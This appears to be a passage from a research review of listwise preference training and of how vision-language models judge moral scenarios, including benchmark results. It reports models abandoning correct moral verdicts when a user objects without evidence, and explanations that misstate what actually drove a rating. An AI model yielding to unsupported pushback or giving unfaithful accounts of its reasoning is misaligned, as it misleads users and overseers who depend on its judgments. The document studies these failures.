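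The remaining third may not come from using lists either. Blume and colleagues' hinge loss stops widening the gap between two items once they are in the right order, however small the gap, whereas the pairwise logistic loss and Plackett-Luce keep widening it. The all-pairs logistic loss might have closed the remaining difference, but they didn't test it.

Plackett-Luce's advantage over DPO also depended on whether Qwen's image encoder was trained. With the encoder frozen, the two methods nearly tied on relevance, at 7.34 for Plackett-Luce and 7.33 for DPO. Training the encoder raised Plackett-Luce to 7.46 and DPO only to 7.35. If moral judgments depend on similar visual details, the result of comparing losses could depend on whether LoRA adapts the encoder.

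### Order and scores in image generators

Image generators learn from preferences in a similar way, but the lists contain pictures that a model might produce. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, combine users' choices about the same caption into a ranked list and train with Plackett-Luce. They report better images than with pairwise DPO. But the list can contain comparisons that no user made. If one person preferred A to B and another preferred B to C, the list also puts A above C. These extra comparisons could account for part of the gain, unless the pairwise baselines had them too.

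*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence about rating values. Its method, Diffusion LAIR, scores every image in a group with the reward model PickScore, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and subtracts the average share from each. Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. Training moves each image's score toward a finite target proportional to its result, so a wide lead doesn't keep growing as it does under ListMLE.

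Wang and colleagues then removed information from the scores but kept the rest of the method. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, as measured by ImageReward, a reward model not used in training.

| Training signal | ImageReward score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.17 |
| RankDPO, an earlier method based on order | 0.40 |
| LAIR with order only, equally spaced | 0.58 |
| LAIR with only the best image marked | 0.78 |
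| LAIR with full scores | 0.81 |

Using the full scores and marking only the best image both beat using the order alone by a wide margin. The second result is surprising because the full order also identifies the best image. The reason may be that the order was equally spaced, which put two nearly identical images as far apart as a good one and a bad one.

LAIR also beat ordinary DPO, which scored 0.35, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The DPO model was an existing one trained on people's choices, while LAIR was trained on PickScore's finer labels. The gain probably comes from both the labels and the way the loss uses them.

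### Do preference-tuned models rank correctly?

A model can write better answers after preference training without learning to rank answers well. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) checked whether well-known models of the time gave the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Most did so for fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, one of these datasets, four models scored 53% or 54% with an adjustment for length and 40% to 42% without it.

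DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, which helps explain this. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 10 higher than the preferred one, a modest gap for two long texts. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss for that pair has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the two are equally likely, so it can drop a long way without changing the order. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking and that the reference model largely determined the final accuracy.

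Haldar and colleagues reported only small gains for Qwen2.5-7B in 2026. The model ordered 67.9% of pairs correctly before any preference training, 68.5% after Plackett-Luce training, and 70.0% with the best of their own losses. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved more, from 48.6% to 52.2% with Plackett-Luce and to 56.6% with the best loss.

Their test was also fairly easy, because one of the five models that wrote the answers was much weaker than the others. The reward model ranked its answer last about 80% of the time. In the data before filtering, always placing that model's answer last and guessing the order of the rest would have ordered about 66% of pairs correctly. The large model may have learned little beyond recognising the weaker model's answers.

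A score head avoids the obstacle Chen and colleagues identified, because its loss acts directly on the scores that produce the ranking and there is no reference order to overcome. Their finding applies more to the untested DPO version of MM-SCALE, in which the VLM would learn to suggest acceptable actions. Such a model could improve its suggestions and still give some actions that people rated lower a higher probability than others they rated higher.

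### What to expect with moral ratings

For moral ratings, the best loss is probably the simple relative of LambdaLoss that weights each pair by the difference between its mean ratings. It gives little weight to close pairs, which are often put in the wrong order when each mean comes from only three ratings. Plain ListMLE and the unweighted all-pairs loss would probably perform similarly to each other and worse than the weighted loss.

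In the experiments above, ListMLE did almost no better than a pairwise loss trained on every pair. Its lead on MM-SCALE is therefore probably because the pairwise baseline had fewer pairs or less suitable training settings.

The case for using distances between labels rests mostly on labels from reward models, and a distance between moral ratings means something different. Two labels in LiPO are far apart when the reward model is confident about which response is better, while two in MM-SCALE are far apart when people graded the two items very differently. With three raters, a wide gap can also arise by chance, and a loss that gives more weight to wide gaps would then amplify the error.

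MM-SCALE's lists are also shorter, typically three or four scenarios per image, so LambdaLoss may lose part of its advantage. It was the only method in LiPO that kept improving reliably as lists grew towards eight responses. Its weighting by position may not suit the task either. A text or image generator needs to get the best output right, which is also why marking only the winner worked so well in LAIR, but a moral scorer also has to tell a bad action from a worse one.

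Any advantage of lists over pairs may be hard to detect at MM-SCALE's size. With about 926 test images, the standard error of within-image pairwise accuracy would be roughly one percentage point, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two losses would be up to 1.4 points. A single training run could easily miss an improvement of two points, which is similar to LambdaLoss's lead on Reddit summaries. Researchers would need several runs per loss, and probably more images, to settle the question.

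## What later tests of moral judgment in these models found

The second version of MM-SCALE shows how well VLMs order moral scenarios without listwise training, which provides a baseline for models trained that way. All the MM-SCALE results below come from this version.

Three of the models are open: LLaVA-OneVision (7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion). The other three are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each model saw an image with one scenario and had to reply with a whole number from 1 to 5. The researchers tried three prompts: a plain request for a rating, the same request with three worked examples, and a request to reason step by step before giving the rating.

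### High NDCG@5 but poor ordering

Pairwise accuracy uses every pair of scenarios that share an image and have mean human ratings at least one point apart. A model gets 1 for rating the preferred scenario higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the reverse, so guessing gives 50% on average. If people rated three scenarios 5, 4 and 2, and the model rated them 4, 4 and 3, the model would tie on the first two scenarios and get the other two pairs right. Its accuracy would be 2.5 out of 3, or 83%.

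| Model | Plain request | Three examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 55.2% | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 58.8% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 57.7% | 56.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.7% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.1% | 59.5% | 55.0% |

The margin of error is about 3 points for most of the open models' results and 6 points for the proprietary models' results. The best result, Qwen3-VL's 61.5%, also has a 6-point margin. Three of the 18 confidence intervals include 50%. No model is clearly ahead, and the proprietary models did no better than much smaller open ones.

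On NDCG@5, the same models and prompts scored between 0.936 and 0.951. These scores are consistent with the best model's accuracy of 62%, because NDCG@5 is high even for a random order, especially on lists this short. For an image with two scenarios rated 4 and 3, the right order scores 1 and the wrong order scores 0.85. A model that guesses therefore averages 0.924, and a model that is right 62% of the time averages 0.942, which is less than 0.02 higher.

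Park and colleagues suggest that the models recover coarse rating levels but fail at finer comparisons. The ratings don't support this very well. If the test scenarios have the same mix of ratings as the whole dataset, a program that always answered 4 would miss the mean human rating by about 1 point on average, closer than any of the models came. The open models also barely separated acceptable from unacceptable scenarios, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.54.

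The proprietary models did somewhat better on AUC, at 0.51 to 0.69, but those scores may be based on very few scenarios. All nine of their average errors are multiples of 0.025, as would happen if each averaged 40 whole-number errors.

### People agree with each other more often

A model can't be expected to reach 100% when the annotators disagree. Park and colleagues therefore use a human reference of 71.8%, the share of pairs on which a held-out annotator agreed with the order given by the other two. The best model scores about halfway between guessing and this reference, and the worst about a seventh of the way.

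The comparison is slightly uneven. It favours the models in one respect, because they are scored against the mean of three ratings, which is less noisy than the mean of two used for the held-out annotator. But if the researchers used all three ratings to select pairs at least a point apart, the held-out annotator's own rating influenced the selection, which would raise the human figure.

Human disagreement could still explain the models' low scores if the models failed mainly on disputed scenarios. The next table shows the results of removing such scenarios in different ways. SD is the standard deviation of a scenario's ratings.

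| Scenarios removed | Held-out annotator | Best model result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 62.0% |
| SD above 1.0 | 79.9% | 66.4% |
| Top 10% by SD | 74.7% | 60.3% |
| Top 20% by SD | 77.9% | 65.8% |
| Ratings of both 1 and 5 | 73.8% | 58.1% |

The gap between people and the best model is 10 points on the full set and 12 to 16 points on the filtered sets, which exclude disputed scenarios. Disputed scenarios are therefore probably not the main cause of the gap.

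### Image against both is the hardest comparison

The errors can be sorted by the annotators' modality labels (text, image or both). The table below averages pairwise accuracy over the six models above and the older Qwen2-VL.

| What the two ratings rested on | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Text and both | 64% | 58% to 70% |
| Text and text | 61% | 56% to 69% |
| Both and both | 58% | 54% to 62% |
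| Image and image | 57% | 54% to 60% |
| Text and image | 51% | 46% to 54% |
| Image and both | 47% | 40% to 53% |

The models performed at or near chance when one rating depended on the image and the other on something else. Park and colleagues consider the last row the most revealing. Both of its scenarios involve the image, but in one the image determines the judgment, while in the other it only changes how the action looks. They conclude that the models can't tell these two roles apart.

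That may be right, but the pairs could also differ in how far apart their ratings are. The researchers explain the high accuracy on text-and-both pairs this way, since scenarios judged on their text tend to have extreme ratings. Image-and-both pairs might be hard because many are only a point apart. Comparing pair types with the same rating gap would settle this. The proprietary models' scores of 40% to 44% are below chance, but their margins of error are about 13 points, so their true accuracy could easily be at chance.

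The image generator mattered little. Accuracy was 55% to 60% on images from Stable Diffusion and 55% to 57% on those from DALL-E 3.

### Why step-by-step reasoning did not help

Asking the models to reason before answering lowered accuracy for three, raised it for two and left one unchanged, although it often helps with mathematics. Park and colleagues found that reasoning made the ratings bunch together. The share of ratings that fell on a model's two most-used numbers rose from 63% to 79% for Claude, from 67% to 83% for Gemini and from 59% to 76% for Qwen2.5-VL.

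Bunched ratings produce ties, and a tie earns only half a point, so more ties can lower a model's accuracy even if it orders the untied pairs just as well. For example, a model that orders 60% of its untied pairs correctly has an overall accuracy of 58% if it ties on 20% of all pairs, and 55% if it ties on half of them. This fits the finding that accuracy on untied pairs stayed roughly the same.

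Ties may not explain all of the fall in Claude's accuracy from 58.3% to 53.1%. For ties alone to cause it, 63% of its previously untied pairs would have to become ties. The margins of error are wide, so some of the drop is probably chance.

Bunching also occurs on questions that aren't moral. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had language models score pairs of answers from 1 to 9 and examined the probability each model assigned to every score. GPT-4o's probabilities were more than twice as spread out without step-by-step reasoning as with it. Reasoning usually made the judgments worse, at least when a model scored each answer rather than choosing between them.

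They also found that a model often favours one of two scenarios even when it gives both the same whole-number rating. For example, its most likely rating for both might be 4, but if it also gives some probability to 5 for one and 3 for the other, their average ratings might be 4.2 and 3.8. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave both answers the same most likely score in 35% of cases, and in those cases the better answer had the higher average score 69% of the time. Using averages throughout raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 72% to 79% without any training.

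A listwise-trained model could beat an untuned model that answers in whole numbers merely because its score head would seldom produce ties. A fair comparison would use the untuned model's average rating.

### Do the stated reasons depend on the image?

A model can reach the human rating for a reason unrelated to the picture. In one MM-SCALE example, an overheated person accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The text makes this seem risky, but the picture shows a concerned adult in a public place in daylight. People rated the action neutral and labelled their judgment as based on both text and image.

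For the grounding test, Park and colleagues used GPT-4o as a verifier. They gave it the image, the scenario and each model's step-by-step explanation, and it judged whether the verdict in the explanation would plausibly change without the image or without the text. Mentioning the image did not by itself count as relying on it. For example, an explanation that mentioned the sunny street but concluded that drinks from strangers are dangerous would count as relying on the text.

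When people had relied on the image, alone or with the text, the verifier found that the models' explanations failed to do so in 54% (Qwen3-VL) to 79% (Claude) of cases. Claude made the opposite error least often, using visual evidence where people had relied on the text alone.

The next table shows the share of explanations based on visual evidence, including a few based on details the model invented.

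| Model | When people relied on the text | When people relied on the image or both |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL | 42% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 41% |

The models used the image almost equally often whether or not people had needed it. Claude's explanations appeal to the image less often in general, but this doesn't reflect an unusual failure to notice when the image matters. Telling a model to use the image more would make it miss the image less often when people needed it, but rely on it more often when they didn't.

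The verifier's labels matched human labels on 71.5% of 200 explanations. Most disagreements were about whether an explanation rested on the image or on both, which doesn't affect the table. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 did only slightly better as verifiers, at 74.0% and 72.5%, though they matched the human labels about 84% of the time on the simpler question of whether visual evidence mattered. Errors of this size would make a real difference between the two columns harder to see, but they are unlikely to hide a large one.

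Individual models' rates are less reliable. On a separate set of 500 scenarios, the share of relevant cases in which Claude failed to use the image fell from 79% to 55%, while LLaVA-OneVision's rose from 55% to 77%. These gaps are too large to be sampling error, and the paper doesn't explain them.

### What happens when the image is removed

An explanation might also misdescribe what produced the rating. To check, Park and colleagues removed the evidence each explanation seemed to rely on, replacing images with a grey patch and scenarios with a generic placeholder. They then asked the model again and counted how often the rating changed by at least one point.

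Removing the text changed the rating in 49% to 66% of cases where the explanation rested on the text, while removing the image changed it in only 31% to 44% of cases where the explanation rested on the image. The researchers conclude that explanations can make the image look important while the rating depends more on the description of the action.

The two removals are hard to compare because the text describes the action, and without it the model has nothing to judge. So it is surprising that a third to a half of the ratings stayed the same without the text, but models that give most scenarios one of two ratings will often repeat a rating by chance.

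For explanations that rested on both sources, the rating changed in 64% to 79% of cases. This may not show that models combine the two, because a case counted if removing either source changed the rating. If the two removals had independent effects at GPT-5.2's separate rates of 62% and 40%, at least one would change the rating 78% of the time, compared with the reported 70%.

Some ratings would change even if the picture's content were irrelevant. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 VLMs to judge how literally a phrase such as "kick the bucket" was meant in a sentence, and told them to ignore any picture. Adding a picture that matched the meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Agreement with human annotators stayed at about 54% because the new errors and new correct answers cancelled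 out. Part of the 31% to 44% in MM-SCALE could be instability of this kind. Replacing the original picture with an unrelated one, as well as with a grey patch, would help to measure it.

An image may affect a model's judgment even when the rating stays the same. *Seeing without Looking*, a 2026 paper on visual benchmarks, reports that a model can give the same answer after its internal support for that answer has weakened considerably. In MM-SCALE, an average rating could fall from 4.3 to 3.7 and the model would still answer 4.

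### Verdicts that change when a user disagrees

In MM-SCALE's ranking tests, the model gives each rating once and no one disputes it. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user objects. They showed 13 VLMs images and asked whether the behaviour in each was morally wrong. Whatever the model answered, the user then disagreed without giving new evidence and asked it to reconsider. The test used 1,264 images from *MORALISE* and 600 from MM-MoralBench.

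On average, the models reversed their verdicts on 23% of the *MORALISE* images and 33% of the MM-MoralBench images. The eight open models averaged 34% and 43%, and the five proprietary models averaged 7% and 16%. InternVL3.5-38B reversed 66% of its *MORALISE* verdicts. It abandoned 61% of its correct answers and corrected 72% of its wrong ones, so it mostly yielded whether its first answer was right or wrong.

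When the user objected, GPT-4o reversed only 2.5% of its *MORALISE* verdicts, but its share of undecided answers rose from 22% to 45%. The reversal figure excludes cases in which the model declined to choose.

More models changed their verdicts from "not morally wrong" to "morally wrong" than the other way, though a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake. LLaVA-v1.6, Qwen3-VL-32B and GPT-4o mini moved mainly in the opposite direction. Qwen2-VL-2B judged almost every image morally wrong in the second round, which looks more like a breakdown than persuasion.

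Rabby and colleagues also tried two remedies that require no training. One prompts the model to reason from visible evidence, and the other discards the conversation and takes a majority vote over five fresh judgments of the image. Majority voting cut InternVL3.5-38B's reversals on MORALISE from 66% to 7%. The evidence prompt cut Qwen3-VL-2B's from 27% to 0.7% but raised those of Qwen3-VL-8B on MM-MoralBench from 7% to 15%. A model can also reverse less often by ignoring valid objections, so a lower reversal rate doesn't by itself show better judgment.

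A scorer like MM-SCALE's doesn't hold conversations, but one could test it similarly by adding "I think this is fine" to the worst scenario in each set and checking whether the scorer ranks that scenario higher.

### The same dilemma in words and in a picture

Pictures can also change a model's moral choice when the facts stay the same. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 84,240 dilemmas in the style of a sandbox video game. They gave them to six VLMs in three forms: a short text, a caption the model had written from the picture (including the words printed in it), and the picture itself.

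One experiment varied how many people an action would save and sacrifice. With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when ten would die to save one, and 60% when one would die to save ten. With the picture, it acted 30% to 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. Switching from text to the picture took LLaVA-v1.6-34B from almost never acting to almost always acting. Captions gave much the same results as text, so the extra detail in the scene did not cause these differences.

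Moral constraints also weakened with pictures. LLaMA-3.2-90B was less willing to act in text dilemmas if doing so meant using harm to one person as a means of saving others, but this reluctance disappeared when pictures were used. Several models also became more willing to act when they stood to benefit. Gemini-2.5-flash was fairly consistent across the three forms in several of the experiments, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the 8-billion-parameter version.

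Yang and colleagues compare this to fast, intuitive thinking in people. A more mundane explanation is that models use words less well when they have to read them from an image. The researchers checked that every model could copy the text with over 95% similarity, but copying a sentence is easier than reasoning from it. MM-SCALE supplies the scenario as ordinary text beside the image, so the effect may be smaller there.

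Pictures do not always push models towards harm. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a game about androids. In one, the player can shoot an android in exchange for information that may protect people. Nine of 12 models chose differently in the full scene than in a text-only version of the dilemma, by a lenient statistical standard. GPT-4.1 mini always shot the android in the text version and never in the full scene.

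The game adds dialogue and a story as well as images, so Li and colleagues tested some of these additions separately on seven models. OpenAI's o3 shot the android 87% of the time with text alone, 64% with dialogue added, 40% with images added and 18% with both. Either addition alone cut GPT-4o's rate from 23% to almost zero, but Mistral Small 3.1's rate rose from 29% to 53% with both.

### Training for better arguments did not improve judgment

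These tests all examine models as they are. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve moral judgment by training a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, using only text. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, each with two duties that nobody could fulfil together, and asked the model to argue each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints.

For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and judged all 28 pairs itself, in both orders. A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties turned these judgments into scores, and reinforcement learning made the winning kind of argument more likely. The preferences came from the model itself, whereas MM-SCALE's come from people.

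| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (lower is better) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story (lower is better) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing (lower is better) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable (higher is better) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more consistent and more direct, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided account and slightly worse at understanding fables. A test of consistency alone would have made the training look successful. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, reduced inconsistency further, to 2.1%, but made the model far more likely to accept the user's framing.

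De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one model size, once per setting, so the small changes might not recur with another model. Two variants, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, showed the same split between consistency and judgment. Human ratings might avoid some of this problem, because a model can't raise its score just by writing in a style it rates highly. But a scorer could still learn to reward the wording people prefer.

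### What a listwise-trained model would have to show

The first requirement is that a VLM trained with ListMLE orders better within images than its untuned version, with the untuned model's average ratings used to break ties. It should also beat the same VLM trained on every pair with a pairwise loss. An accuracy near 72% would match a single annotator. The test images have to be new to the model, but a model trained on the first version's data may already have seen many of the second version's images.

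A model could still improve its ordering using only the text. If it uses the picture properly, a grey patch should lower its accuracy on pairs that people judged by the image and make little difference to pairs they judged by the text. The most informative pairs set a judgment based on the image against one based on both image and text. Untuned models do no better than chance on these pairs. The relevant result is a change in the order of the scores, not their level. The grounding test doesn't apply directly, since a score head gives no explanation.

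The ranking should also stay the same after irrelevant changes, such as adding an unrelated second picture or a user's unsupported opinion. It should seldom change when an accurate caption replaces the image, provided the caption includes the details people relied on for their judgments.

No published study appears to have run any of these tests on a moral scorer trained with a listwise method. The second version of MM-SCALE leaves training methods that improve ordering within an image to future work, although the first version had already trained four models on that kind of order.
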